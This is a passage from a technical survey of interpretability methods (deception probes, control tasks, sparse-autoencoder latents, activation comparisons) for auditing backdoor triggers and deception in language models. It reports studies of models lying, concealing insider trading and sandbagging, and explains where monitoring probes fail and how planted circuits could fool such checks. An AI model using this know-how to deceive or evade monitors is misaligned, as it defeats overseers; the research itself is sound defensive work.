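The most encouraging results come from Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*. They tried two training sets, one with contrasting instructions to be honest or deceptive and one with responses to simple role-playing scenarios. They tested the probes on more realistic behaviour by Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, including concealing insider trading and deliberately underperforming on safety evaluations. AUROCs ranged from 0.96 to 0.999. At a threshold that gave a 1% false positive rate on chat unrelated to deception, their probe detected 95–99% of the deceptive responses.

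That 1% does not measure how often the probe fires on honest answers in situations where deception is possible, which is a harder test. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues themselves consider the performance insufficient for a robust defence. Natarajan and colleagues report that the probe sometimes fired on completely honest responses. Their own baseline probe, trained for a smaller model, Gemma 2 9B, with the same kind of instruction pair, flagged many innocuous pieces of fiction.

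In one example from Natarajan and colleagues, the model plays a Boeing spokesperson with orders to protect the company's reputation, even by leaving things out. An airline executive asks whether Boeing knew about software problems in the 737 MAX before its crashes. The model gives the answer that they count as truthful, but the baseline probe marks it as deceptive. A probe trained with instructions about overt lies correctly marks it as honest. They suggest that the baseline probe may mark a true answer as deceptive when the role calls for a lie. A search for deceptive behaviour could easily produce scenarios that give the model a role and a motive to lie, and the baseline probe would then give a high score whether or not the model lied.

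To find out which choices matter, Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes with different instruction pairs, factual statements, layers and token positions. The instruction pair explained 70.6% of the variance in performance, the layer 2.7%, the choice of statements 2.5% and the token positions 0.6%. On Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, the instruction pair explained 71.0%. The experiment compared only three layers in Gemma, so it does not show that the choice of layer matters little across the whole model.

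They next wrote instruction pairs for 16 types of deception, such as evasion, concealment and lying under pressure, and tested the resulting probes on ten datasets.

| Probe | Mean AUROC over ten datasets | Gain over baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline instruction pair | 0.689 | – |
| One probe chosen for all datasets | 0.721 | 0.032 |
| Best targeted probe for each dataset | 0.797 | 0.108 |

Natarajan and colleagues note that the last row is an upper bound, because they picked the best probe for each dataset by its results on that same dataset. Two other tests suggest that the gain is partly real. When they chose the best probe on half of a dataset, it also came first on the other half in 45% of cases, compared with 6% by chance. On synthetic data for each type of deception, the matching probe beat the baseline for 12 of the 16 types, but it was among the best three for only eight.

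A researcher who wants to check an input for "deception" therefore has to decide which kind to test for. For deliberate wrong answers, the baseline had an AUROC of 0.518, barely better than guessing, while probes trained on concealment reached 0.657. For lies about well-known facts under pressure, the baseline scored 0.374, which means it usually rated honest answers as more deceptive than lies, while a targeted probe reached 0.697. Even probes matched to the kind of deception are too weak to judge a single candidate input.

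Probes trained on examples from the test datasets did far better, with an AUROC of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. When genuine triggers are available, training on some of them and testing on the rest is better than relying on a general instruction to deceive. A researcher doesn't need a separate probe for every word for lying, because the scores for evasion, exaggeration, false alarms, forgery, tricks and white lies were so closely correlated that agreement among those probes adds little evidence.

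### Control tasks

A probe could score well by learning the task itself, even if the model represents nothing like the concept. Hewitt and Liang (2019) devised a test for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They studied probes that read parts of speech, such as noun or verb, from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 part-of-speech tags and used that tag wherever the word occurred. Grammar doesn't help predict these tags, so a probe can predict them only by recognising each word and memorising its tag.

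Selectivity is a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points, so its high accuracy on the real task was weak evidence of what ELMo represents. This is one reason to prefer linear probes.

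A control task assigns random labels according to a feature of the input, and it rules out memorisation of that feature only. In Hewitt and Liang's experiment, the feature was word identity. A probe that reads whole prompts may be more likely to use length, layout or position as a shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts the method to probes that predict whether patching an activation from a chain of reasoning will succeed. Patches from early positions succeed more often, so a probe could do well from position alone. One control therefore gives every activation at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position. All 50 probes at the paper's main layers beat the shuffled version, by an average of 0.284 AUROC for one model and 0.263 for the other.

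For an audit probe, the researcher could likewise shuffle the labels among prompts with the same layout. This works only if the training data contain both audits and non-audits in each layout, which the data for Devbunova's first probe did not. Random labels would not have exposed that probe's reliance on layout, because layout was a real pattern in the data, though not the intended one.

Difference-of-means probes need a different control, because they have no training step in which to memorise labels. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, starts from matched pairs of activations, $a_i$ with the concept and $b_i$ without it, and randomly reverses some of the differences before averaging:

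$$d(s)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}s_i\,(a_i-b_i),\qquad s_i\in\{-1,+1\}$$

The random signs remove the concept from the direction but keep the prompts, the averaging and the choice of layer. Noël applied this control to published evaluation-awareness scores for four models. Each score was the largest distance of the AUROC from 0.5 at any layer. Directions with no information about evaluation reached between 70% and 116% of the published scores, partly because the score takes the best of many layers. The test set was also easy to separate by vocabulary: a classifier that only counted words reached an AUROC of 0.993. A high score on such a test set doesn't show that the probe detects more than wording.

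Noël also varied the phrases that presented a task as an evaluation or as ordinary use, while keeping the task text identical. Two directions made with the same phrases and different tasks had a cosine of 0.9995, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones. With different phrases, the cosine fell to 0.37. The paper is about comparing models, but the result also matters for a single candidate, because a direction made with one choice of phrases may largely encode those phrases. It is safer to build several directions with different phrases and check whether the candidate scores high on all of them.

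### Interpreting high and low scores

Several explanations remain possible even after careful calibration, and each one suggests a different test.

| Score | Possible explanation | Follow-up test |
|---|---|---|
| High | The input engages the concept | Score it with a probe that learned from other examples and played no part in the search |
| High | The input is about a related topic | Score texts on that topic in which the concept is absent |
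| High | Certain words or the layout raise the score | Change them while keeping the meaning |
| High | The activation lies outside the usual range | Compare it with optimised controls and rescale it to an ordinary length |
| Low | The input is a bypass | Check that the probe detects genuine triggers under the same conditions |
| Low | The layer or position is wrong | Find where the probe detects held-out genuine triggers, and read the candidate there |
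| Low | The concept takes a form missing from the training data | Train a probe on examples of that form |

The test for wording is hard to apply to nonsense inputs, because they have no meaning to preserve. The researcher can instead delete one token at a time and record both the score and the output. If deleting "audit" from an optimised input removes the high score but the model still answers wrongly, the score depended on that word and the wrong answers did not. A deletion that also restores the right answers is less informative, because it may just have broken the input.

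Activations outside the usual range can mislead a linear probe because its score has no upper limit. If an activation triples in length without changing direction, $w\cdot x$ triples too. The score for a weak resemblance to the concept can then exceed the threshold, and a logistic probe will convert it to a probability close to 1. Many language models rescale activations before each layer processes them, so the extra length may affect the probe more than the rest of the network. If the high score disappears when the researcher rescales the activation to the typical length for genuine triggers, that score is weak evidence for the concept.

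A low probe score may reflect the choice of layer, so it does not prove a bypass. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, the largest model, with 27 billion parameters, had to answer in eight unusual styles, such as that of a pirate. A probe at layer 27 had an average AUROC of 0.485 on these answers, while a probe at layer 34, also trained without those styles, averaged about 0.92. The paper credits more varied training data with solving the problem, but adding four of the styles to the training set raised the average on the other four only from 0.921 to 0.983, so most of the difference appears to come from the layer.

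The same paper trained a probe on false answers that the 27-billion-parameter model gave under instruction, and tested it on answers that contradicted the model's apparent beliefs. The AUROC was 0.147, so the lies usually scored lower than the honest answers. Retraining such probes at the best layer for the new kind of deception made the average result slightly worse. The averages in that comparison don't match the paper's table of results, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

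*Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (Yoo and Skapars, 2026) shows that activations can contain a signal that a probe misses. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a probe trained on role-played deception reached an AUROC of only 0.606 on sandbagging. A probe trained on sandbagging examples reached 0.869 using only the 100 directions along which the role-play data varied most. The first probe missed sandbagging because it had learned the wrong combination of directions.

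A low score can also be ambiguous even when the probe seems well made. Devbunova's second probe, which still worked when the layout changed, labelled none of 920 prompts from two safety benchmarks as evaluations. They were test items, but most of them probably looked like ordinary harmful requests. The probe may have missed a kind of test it was not trained to detect, or the model may not have represented these prompts as tests.

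Some studies find probes that generalise more widely. *Rift* (2026) reports that a linear deception probe trained on Qwen models also worked on two other model families, and that the signal carried over between languages even after the researchers padded honest prompts to the length of the prompts that asked for lies. However, because the prompts asked for the lies, the probe may have learned to recognise the request. *The Impact of Off-Policy Training Data on Probe Generalisation* (2025) finds that, among several behaviours, probes for deception and sandbagging are especially sensitive to a change of domain, while probes for behaviours that are visible in the text are less affected.

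This can make a low score uninformative, as the hypothetical figures from the earlier calculation show. Of 1,000 search results, 200 engage the concept, and the probe fires on 30% of the other 800. If the probe detects 90% of the 200, it gives low scores to the 20 it misses and to 560 inputs that don't engage the concept, so an input with a low score has only a 3% chance of engaging it. But if the 200 engage the concept in an unfamiliar form and the probe detects only 30% of them, it misses 140. The chance is then 140 in 700, or 20%, the same as before the researcher used the probe.

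## Reading the concept with sparse-autoencoder features

A probe measures only one concept, so when the score is low, the researcher can't tell what the input activated instead. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) splits the same activation into features from a list of thousands, which the researcher doesn't have to name in advance. This helps with inputs that work in unexpected ways. But the features are learned in training rather than chosen by anyone, and their published labels are often unreliable.

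### Encoder and decoder

The encoder converts an activation *x* into a list of latent strengths $h_j$:

$$z_j = w_j\cdot x + b_j,\qquad h_j=\begin{cases} z_j & \text{if } z_j>\theta_j\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Each latent has its own reading direction $w_j$, so $z_j$ is a dot product plus an offset, as in a linear probe. In the JumpReLU design, which Antoun and colleagues mainly used in their study of the Gaperon backdoors, the threshold $\theta_j$ removes weak readings. Another common design, TopK, keeps a fixed number of the largest readings.

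The decoder rebuilds the activation from the latents that remain:

$$\hat{x}=b_{\text{dec}}+\sum_j h_j d_j$$

Here $d_j$ is the direction that latent *j* contributes. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder so that $\hat{x}$ stays close to *x* while few latents are active. The training objective doesn't reward latents for matching human concepts or for affecting the model's output. The reconstruction error, $x-\hat{x}$, is the part of *x* that the autoencoder fails to capture.

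### From genuine triggers to a score

Many public SAEs come with a short description of each latent, written by a language model that saw the texts that activate the latent most strongly. Searching these descriptions for "audit" is quick, but choosing latents by what they respond to is safer because the descriptions can be inaccurate. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found a latent that picked out places in Italy with an AUROC of 0.989, but its description was "names of researchers and scientific authors", so a keyword search for Italy would have missed it.

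1. Run the SAE on genuine triggers and controls, at a fixed layer and position, and rank the latents by how well they separate the two groups.
2. Test the best ones on triggers and controls that played no part in the ranking, and set their thresholds there.
3. Score the candidate on the latents that pass.
4. Compare all the latents active on the candidate with those active on genuine triggers and on each kind of control.
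5. Check how well the SAE reconstructs the candidate's activation.

For the ranking, Kantamneni and colleagues use the difference between the average strengths in the two groups:

$$\Delta_j=\left|\frac{1}{n_+}\sum_{i\in\text{triggers}}h_j(x_i)-\frac{1}{n_-}\sum_{i\in\text{controls}}h_j(x_i)\right|$$

This ranking favours latents with large values. The F1 score that Antoun and colleagues used depends only on whether a latent is active, so a weak activation counts as much as a strong one. The second step matters with either ranking because there are so many latents. In an SAE with 16,384 latents, about 16 would pass a one-in-a-thousand test by chance.

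A latent can also separate triggers from controls for a reason that the controls don't rule out. In one of Antoun and colleagues' SAEs, latent 11807 reached an F1 of 0.999 for both the French trigger and the German one. The controls for each trigger did not include the other, so the French results alone would have made the latent look specific to the French trigger. Of the 27 layers of the 8-billion-parameter model where the comparison was possible, 13 had such shared latents, but none of 10 layers of the 1-billion-parameter model did.

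For the fourth step, the overlap between two sets of active latents is the number they share divided by the number active in at least one of them. If the candidate activates 60 latents, a genuine trigger activates 50, and they share 20, the overlap is 20/90, or 22%. To interpret that figure, the researcher needs to know the typical overlap between two genuine triggers and between a trigger and a control. Dropping latents that are active on nearly every text also helps, since these raise every overlap. The latents that only the candidate activates are often the most informative, because they suggest what it might be doing instead.

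The fifth step guards against reading a poor copy of the activation. The share of the activation's variation that the SAE misses is

$$\frac{\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2}{\lVert x-\bar{x}\rVert^2}$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the average activation on ordinary text. If this share is much larger for the candidate than for genuine triggers, the list of active latents is incomplete. If it is equally large for optimised controls, the SAE probably handles optimised text badly in general.

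Even a small reconstruction error can contain the part of *x* that matters to the output, so the researcher should also replace *x* with $\hat{x}$ inside the model and check whether the output stays the same. For their ablations, Antoun and colleagues required that at least half of the triggered prompts still switch language with the reconstruction in place and no latent removed. One of their SAEs for the layer-15 activations had a latent that detected the French trigger with an F1 of 1.000, but the SAE's reconstruction lost whatever caused the switch, and none of the triggered prompts continued in French. If a found input's wrong answers also disappear when $\hat{x}$ replaces *x*, the active latents can't explain them.

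### Activations beyond the natural range

ContextBench includes a task that measures how strongly a search can activate chosen latents. Graham and colleagues selected 205 latents, 102 from Gemma-2-2B and 103 from Llama-3.1-8B. These vary in how often they activate, how many different words activate them, and whether they activate on single tokens or whole passages. For each latent, EPO ran three times from random web text, rewriting a 36-token prompt over 150 rounds. Two variants of EPO also used another model. In one, GPT-4o proposed more natural versions of the prompts, and in the other, a diffusion language model kept the most strongly activating tokens and replaced many of the rest.

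The published comparison appears to cover only the Gemma latents. Among sufficiently fluent texts, all three versions of EPO beat the strongest training-corpus examples on about 95–97% of latents. GPT-4o alone, given the published descriptions and those examples, did so on only 17%.

Some of the descriptions were inaccurate. Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of latents, had a misleading description of one latent that responded mostly to the number "1". EPO found texts that activated this latent strongly, while the description misled GPT-4o. For another latent, the corpus examples suggested recent celebrities, but the search got stronger activations with famous people from the past. Optimised texts can therefore help correct a label. A strong activation on a found input may also show that the label is wrong, rather than that the input engages the labelled concept.

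On average, these texts activated the latents at more than three times the corpus maximum, and the highest activations were more than 20 times that maximum. The exact ratios may be inaccurate, because one corpus example was 35 times the supposed maximum when Graham and colleagues measured it again. Still, the search clearly found texts that activate the latents much more strongly than ordinary text does.

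A reading at three times the natural maximum is better treated as a warning than as very strong evidence for the concept. The latent's description is based on texts in the natural range, and nobody has checked what the latent responds to beyond it. A search can also build up a high reading from many small accidental matches. Suppose that a real audit log produces a reading of 10. An optimised text that has nothing to do with audits can produce the same reading by activating fifty unrelated directions with a strength of 4 each, if each overlaps the audit latent's reading direction by 0.05 (50 × 4 × 0.05 = 10). In ordinary text, such overlaps are as likely to be negative as positive and mostly cancel out, but a search that targets the latent selects words whose overlaps add up.

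A search for an output doesn't reward these matches directly, but it can still push the activation into a region that was rare in the SAE's training data, so a reading within the range of genuine triggers is better evidence than one far above it. When a candidate exceeds the range, the researcher should check how often optimised controls reach the same value, and whether the latent is still active after the activation is rescaled to an ordinary length. Reconstruction error matters most in these cases, and Graham and colleagues don't report it for their optimised texts.

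### Detecting, routing and producing the output

Because a latent can detect a trigger without affecting the output, *LLM Forensics* distinguishes three roles among the latents in Gaperon. Some detect the trigger, some pass its effect on through the network, and some track the output after the model has determined it. To tell them apart, Antoun and colleagues removed up to ten of the highest-ranked latents on triggered prompts and added single latents to prompts without a trigger.

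They trained SAEs on three kinds of activation at layer 15: the output of the attention heads, the output of the feed-forward block (MLP), and the residual stream, which is the running total that every layer reads and adds to. The best results for the 8-billion-parameter model, from SAEs trained on extra triggered text, were as follows.

| Trigger | Activations | Best F1 | Fall in target language after removal | Target language after adding a latent |
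|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | Attention | 1.000 | 2 points | 2% |
| French | MLP | 1.000 | 2 points | 2% |
| French | Residual stream | 1.000 | 79 points | 89% |
| German | Attention | 1.000 | 1 point | 0% |
| German | MLP | 1.000 | 4 points | 0% |
| German | Residual stream | 1.000 | 92 points | 0% |

The figures show that F1 does not predict causal effect, although those in a row can come from different SAEs. For French, the best latent in each of the four MLP autoencoders had an F1 of 1.000, but removing the chosen latents never lowered the share of French by more than two points. The two interventions can also give different results. Removing the German latents stopped the switch completely, but adding one to an ordinary prompt never produced German. Antoun and colleagues suggest that the model saw too little German in training for a single direction to make it produce the language.

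A test that takes less compute can also give misleading results. It estimates the effect of removing a latent by multiplying the latent's strength by the gradient of the output with respect to that latent. By this measure, the two best French latents at the last layer were among the 20 most influential latents on 92% of prompts, yet they belong to the group whose ablation failed to suppress French.

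Knowing the latents' roles lets us ask which part of the trigger mechanism an input found by search engages, not just whether it engages the mechanism. With an alternative trigger, latents that detect the genuine trigger's wording may stay inactive even though the later mechanism is active.

| Trigger detectors | Routing latents | Output latents | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | Active | Active | The genuine trigger or a close variant |
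| Inactive | Active | Active | An alternative trigger |
| Inactive | Inactive | Active | A bypass |
| Active | Inactive | Inactive | Text that resembles the trigger without its effect |

An ordinary request to translate into French would probably give the third pattern. Researchers can use the table only after they have established each latent's role on genuine triggers. This was easier in Gaperon because the French trigger's path had already been mapped. Antoun and colleagues point out that the same roles may be at different layers or positions in other backdoors. A latent can also have more than one role, and some of the residual-stream latents both detected the trigger and affected the output.

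### Split, absorbed and missing concepts

The second and third patterns rely on some latents being inactive, which is weak evidence because SAEs often represent a concept incompletely. A concept may be split over several latents. An SAE could have one latent for financial audits, another for system logs and a third for safety tests, but none for audits in general. The researcher then has to combine the three, and their false positives add up. If each latent responds to 1% of controls, together they may respond to as many as 3%. Kantamneni and colleagues found that probes on more latents generally performed better, which is consistent with information about a concept being spread across latents.

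In absorption, which Chanin and colleagues described in 2024, a general latent fails to activate on some examples because the decoder direction of a more specific latent already includes the general latent's direction. Training encourages this because the sparsity penalty is lower with one active latent than with two. For example, a latent for being evaluated might activate on most tests but not on a well-known benchmark that has its own latent. The researcher can look for absorption by computing the cosine between a probe direction for the concept and the decoder direction of each latent active on the candidate input. If a latent labelled as a benchmark has a large cosine with the probe direction for being evaluated, the concept may be present even though its main latent is inactive.

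Some concepts hardly appear among an SAE's latents, especially if they were rare in its training data. Antoun and colleagues varied the share of triggered text in that data. At layer 26, the best F1 for the French trigger was 0.17 with no triggered text, 0.30 with about 0.02%, and 0.87 with about 1%. The condition with no triggered text resembles an audit by someone who suspects a backdoor but doesn't know the trigger. At layer 15, an SAE trained without triggered text had a latent that could switch ordinary prompts to French 91% of the time. But when the SAE's reconstruction replaced the original activations, only 16% of triggered prompts continued in French, so the SAE had learned a direction for producing French but lost most of the trigger's effect. Adding genuine triggers to the training data helps with those triggers but may help less with alternative ones.

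These weaknesses matter more because Kantamneni and colleagues found that adding SAE probes to simpler ones did not improve detection of known concepts on average. They used 113 classification tasks, mainly with Gemma-2-9B. For each task, they trained SAE probes on the 16 or 128 latents whose means differed most between classes, and five other kinds of probe on the original activations. They chose the best probe on validation data, with and without SAE probes among the options, and compared the results on new data. With plenty of balanced training data, they chose an SAE probe for 14 tasks, and including SAE probes slightly lowered average performance. They also found no average improvement with scarce data, unbalanced classes or wrong labels.

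SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression when the test texts differed from the training texts. One latent detected the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 after translation into French, and it did not activate on the French phrase itself. Optimised inputs may differ from ordinary text much more than a translation does. When labelled triggers are available, a logistic regression probe is therefore the better first test for a known concept.

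### Latents labelled as deception

Researchers studying deception often lack genuine triggers to contrast, so they choose latents by their labels instead. DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested what such latents do when a model lies in *The Secret Agenda*. They adapted the party game Secret Hitler, in which a hidden leader wins by being elected. The prompt makes the model the secret Fascist Leader, gives it an invented record of five rounds and part of a sixth, and has other players demand to know its party. Saying "Liberal" is a lie that could win the game. All 38 models they tested lied at least once.

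They then searched Gemma Scope, a public set of SAEs for Gemma 2, for latents whose labels contained words such as "deception" and "falsehood". Latents labelled "deception and betrayal", "falsehoods in political speech" and "deception and manipulation" were inactive during most of the lies. Only one, labelled as secrecy in interactions, activated reliably. In Llama 3.3 70B, they turned up and down more than 100 hand-picked latents related to deception or identity, and the model generally went on lying. Turning down a latent for bananas did stop the model from mentioning bananas.

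The steering result had exceptions. Suppressing three latents at once occasionally prevented the lie but badly damaged the text, and turning up the "people falling for deception or trickery" latent could make the model lie where it otherwise didn't. DeLeeuw and colleagues acknowledge that they ran few trials per model and that they prompted the model to play "ruthlessly to win". The model may have treated the lie as a move in a game rather than as deception. The paper reports no activation strengths for the deception latents, and an appendix describes two of the mostly inactive ones as "consistently flagged", which fits poorly with the main result.

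A latent labeled "deception and betrayal" may respond to texts about deceit, such as novels or news reports, and not to the model's own lies. Keyword searches can't tell these apart, but comparing two versions of the same game record could. The researcher could change only the role, so that "I am a Liberal" is a lie in one version and true in the other. Any latent whose activation on those words differs between the versions would be a candidate for representing lying, though it might only represent the assigned role.

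DeLeeuw and colleagues came closer to running a contrast, using 149 prompts about insider trading. They ignored the labels and compared all latents between responses that made the trade and responses that refused. The two groups formed visibly separate clusters, but the latents that differed most concerned financial transactions, market regulation, quantities and code for executing trades. These latents may have reflected the content of the responses, since a response that makes a trade contains more trading language. The study shows that such latents can separate the two kinds of response, but not that they detect deception.

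### Finding an unexpected route

The strongest reason to use an SAE is that it can suggest explanations nobody thought to test. In one of Kantamneni and colleagues' tasks, a single latent distinguished human writing from ChatGPT text with an AUROC of 0.82, although it responded mainly to full stops and other punctuation. They checked the data and found that the ChatGPT texts more often ended with a full stop and the human texts with a space. A probe for "written by an AI" would have scored well without revealing this.

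Plain probes could have exposed the same flaw. When Kantamneni and colleagues ran their logistic probe over 2.8 million tokens of other text, it too scored highest on punctuation. But training a probe requires a labelled dataset, and a researcher with one strange input has none for the unknown route. The researcher can apply an existing SAE to that input immediately and get several possible explanations, whereas a probe gives a single direction.

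For example, in the story where EPO used "shingles" to make "rash" more likely, a probe for hastiness might give a low score, which would suggest a bypass but not explain it. If latents for skin conditions were active just before the final word, and inactive in versions of the story where "rash" means hasty, it would be much more plausible that the medical sense of "rash" had made the word more likely. The position matters because these latents would presumably be active on the word "shingles" whether or not they affected the ending. The researcher could test whether they did by removing them and seeing if "rash" becomes less likely.

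## Comparing activations with those of genuine triggers

A probe or a latent measures one direction of an activation. A researcher who has genuine triggers can also compare the whole activation from a found input with those from the triggers, layer by layer. This doesn't require a label for the concept, and it can show where in the network the two kinds of input begin to produce similar activations, which helps assess the claim that they share a route. But activations can be similar for several reasons, including that the inputs lead to the same output.

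### A layer-by-layer check from image classifiers

The method comes from earlier work on vision. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) studied feature visualisations, which are images produced by a search that maximises the activation of one unit in a network. Researchers use these images to learn what the unit responds to, assuming that the network processes them much as it processes natural images. Geirhos and colleagues tested this assumption on Inception-V1, an image classifier whose last layer has one unit for each class it recognises, so it is clear what each of those units stands for.

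At every layer they measured the similarity of three kinds of pairs: two photographs of the same class, two photographs of different classes, and a photograph paired with an optimised image for its class. Their measure was Spearman's rank correlation, which ranks the values in each activation and checks how well the two rankings agree. They then rescaled the result for the optimised images:

$$S_\ell=\frac{s_\ell^{\text{opt}}-s_\ell^{\text{diff}}}{s_\ell^{\text{same}}-s_\ell^{\text{diff}}}$$

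Here $s_\ell$ is the average similarity at layer $\ell$ for each kind of pair. A score of 1 means the optimised image resembles photographs of its class as much as they resemble each other, and 0 means it resembles them no more than photographs of other things do. Suppose that at some layer the correlation is 0.50 between two cat photographs, 0.20 between a cat photograph and an aeroplane photograph, and 0.23 between a cat photograph and an optimised cat image. The score is (0.23 − 0.20)/(0.50 − 0.20) = 0.1. Without the rescaling, a reader might mistake 0.23 for a modest resemblance.

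The score stayed near 0 through the first two thirds of Inception-V1's layers. In many of these layers, photographs of cats were about as similar to photographs of pizza as to optimised images of cats. The score rose only in the last third. Two other measures of similarity showed the same pattern. The experiment covered one network and ten randomly chosen classes, with ten optimised images for each. Geirhos and colleagues smoothed the curve over neighbouring layers, so it doesn't show exactly where the rise begins.

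A reviewer suggested that the optimised images might score low because they are unlike the photographs in the training data. To test this, Geirhos and colleagues recalculated the two reference levels with photographs from two other collections, one of which contains none of the classes the network was trained on. Photographs of the same class in these collections still resembled each other far more than optimised images resembled photographs, except in the last few layers. An ordinary change in image source therefore doesn't explain the result. Geirhos and colleagues accept, however, that optimised images may be much further from the training data than either collection is.

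For the audit trigger, genuine audit logs would replace the photographs of the same class, and maintenance logs would replace the photographs of another class. Texts of different lengths don't line up token by token, so the researcher has to compare activations at one fixed position, such as the last token before the answer. The score is unreliable where the two reference levels are nearly equal. If they differ by only 0.02, an error of 0.01 in one similarity can shift the score by 0.5. Geirhos and colleagues left out layers where the difference was below 0.01.

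An alternative trigger should also score near 0 in the early layers, because its words are different, but its score should rise once the model begins to process it in the same way as the genuine trigger. A low early score is therefore not evidence of a bypass. A score that stays low until just before the output is more suspicious, provided that other genuine triggers held out of the reference set score high in the middle layers.

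### A circuit that separates optimised images from photographs

Geirhos and colleagues also deliberately built a network in which optimised images take a different route. They added a new unit, A, to Inception-V1 and connected it to two existing units, one that responds to feathers and one that responds to doughnuts. A copies either the feather unit or the doughnut unit, depending on how a small classifier labels the input image.

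1. The classifier outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for an optimised image.
2. Two intermediate units carry the feather signal and the doughnut signal towards A.
3. The classifier's output pushes one of the two intermediate units so far below zero that it passes nothing on.
4. On photographs, A receives only the feather signal. During a search, it receives only the doughnut signal.

Searching for an image that maximises A would produce a doughnut, although A responds to feathers in every photograph. The classifier was right on 99.49% of held-out test images. When Geirhos and colleagues used such circuits to shuffle the visualisations of the entire last layer, the network's accuracy on photographs fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

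A different construction needs no classifier. It relies on optimised images usually activating units much more strongly than photographs do. Geirhos and colleagues added components that stay inactive until the activation exceeds anything seen on photographs. With these components, all 512 units in one layer of another network, ResNet-50, produced nearly identical visualisations, and accuracy didn't change. In ContextBench, searches targeting latents also produced activations far beyond the natural range, so a language model could in principle contain components that only optimised text activates.

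Nobody had planted such a circuit in the ordinary Inception-V1, and the low scores there don't prove that it contains one. But the circuit does show why passing the check proves little. A strong response from A looks the same whether the feather unit or the doughnut unit caused it, and so does everything that later layers compute from A alone. Geirhos and colleagues therefore describe their check as necessary but not sufficient. Failing it counts against a visualisation, but passing it doesn't establish that the network processes the image as it would a natural one.

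### Why similarity near the output is weak evidence

Two inputs that produce the same output must have something in common just before the output. In a language model, the logit of a token is essentially the dot product of the final activation *h* with a fixed list of weights for that token. If the model gives the wrong answer B instead of the right answer A, then

$$(w_B-w_A)\cdot h>0$$

whatever the reason for the mistake. A bypass has to satisfy this condition just as a genuine trigger does.

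A shared answer can greatly increase a similarity score. Suppose that a genuine trigger and a bypass each shift the final activation by 4 units in the direction that favours B and by 3 units in a second direction. The second direction is different for each input, and all three directions are orthogonal. Each shift has a length of 5, and their cosine is (4 × 4)/(5 × 5) = 0.64. All of this similarity comes from the shared shift towards B, so if the researcher removes that direction and compares what is left, the cosine is 0.

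That subtraction works best at the last layer, where the output weights are known to apply. In earlier layers, the researcher can instead change the lower reference level, using inputs that produce the same wrong answer for a reason unrelated to the trigger. The following similarities to genuine triggers are hypothetical.

| Input compared with genuine triggers | Similarity |
|---|---|
| Other genuine triggers | 0.90 |
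| Maintenance logs, followed by right answers | 0.10 |
| Questions that are too hard, followed by the same wrong answers | 0.60 |
| The candidate | 0.65 |

With maintenance logs as the lower reference, the candidate scores (0.65 − 0.10)/(0.90 − 0.10) = 0.69, which looks like a good match. With innocent wrong answers as the lower reference, it scores only (0.65 − 0.60)/(0.90 − 0.60) = 0.17, so most of the apparent match was due to the answer being wrong.

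In a multiple-choice test, the researcher can also compare the candidate with genuine triggers on questions where the model chose a different letter. Both answers are then wrong, but the letters differ, so any remaining similarity in the activations has to come from something more general than the letter. That could still be confusion, so the comparison with hard questions remains necessary.

### The direction of a backdoor

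In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) compare activations to test whether an optimised image uses a backdoor. They trained image classifiers on partly altered data. In one version, they put a small white square in the corner of 10% of the training images and labelled them all as a single target class. The resulting network classifies most ordinary images correctly but assigns nearly every image with the square to the target class.

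A search can change the pixels of a clean image until the network gives it the target label. Abad and colleagues point out that this alone doesn't show that the image activated the backdoor. If a cat image ends up labelled as a dog, the search may have exploited the backdoor, or it may have added features that the network associates with real dogs. The argument is sound. The first case is the image counterpart of an alternative trigger, and the second is the counterpart of a bypass.

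To tell the two apart, they calculate a backdoor direction with a difference-of-means probe. This direction is the difference between the average activations for images with the trigger and for the same images without it, scaled to a length of 1. The activations come from the layer just before the final classification, which represents each image with 512 numbers.

They then tested whether moving along this direction produces the target label. For each of 100 clean images from CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes, they shifted the activation along the direction by a fraction α of the distance to the triggered image's activation. The average probability of the target class rose from about 7% at α = 0 to about 90% at α = 0.6 and nearly 100% at α = 1. The shift needed to produce the target label varied considerably between images.

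Finally, they ran a search that rewards the target label and alignment with the backdoor direction together:

$$J(x)=-\text{CE}(f(x),y_t)+\beta\,\langle \varphi_\ell(x),d_\ell\rangle$$

The first term is high when the network *f* gives image *x* the target label $y_t$. The second, weighted by β, is the dot product of the image's activation $\varphi_\ell(x)$ with the backdoor direction $d_\ell$. For the white-square backdoor in one CIFAR-10 network, the search succeeded on 99.8% of images. Abad and colleagues regard the successful images as alternative triggers because they look different from the trained trigger and the search optimized them to use the same internal direction.

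### Whether the images needed the backdoor

Several features of the experiment weaken that conclusion. One is the definition of the backdoor region, the set of activations that the trigger is supposed to lead into. The paper first describes this region as a part of all activations that receive the target label, but later defines it as all of them. Under the later definition, the region includes ordinary photographs that really belong to the target class, as well as every image from a successful search. The argument that the target label is not enough then fails, because receiving that label is the same as being in the region.

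The alignment of the found images can't provide the missing evidence, because the search maximised it. A high reading mainly confirms that the optimisation worked, as it would for a probe used as a search target. Images from a standard search, which optimised only for the target label, are better evidence. They aligned less with the backdoor direction than the other images did in every setting, but Abad and colleagues describe the two alignments as similar and infer that both searches reach the backdoor region.

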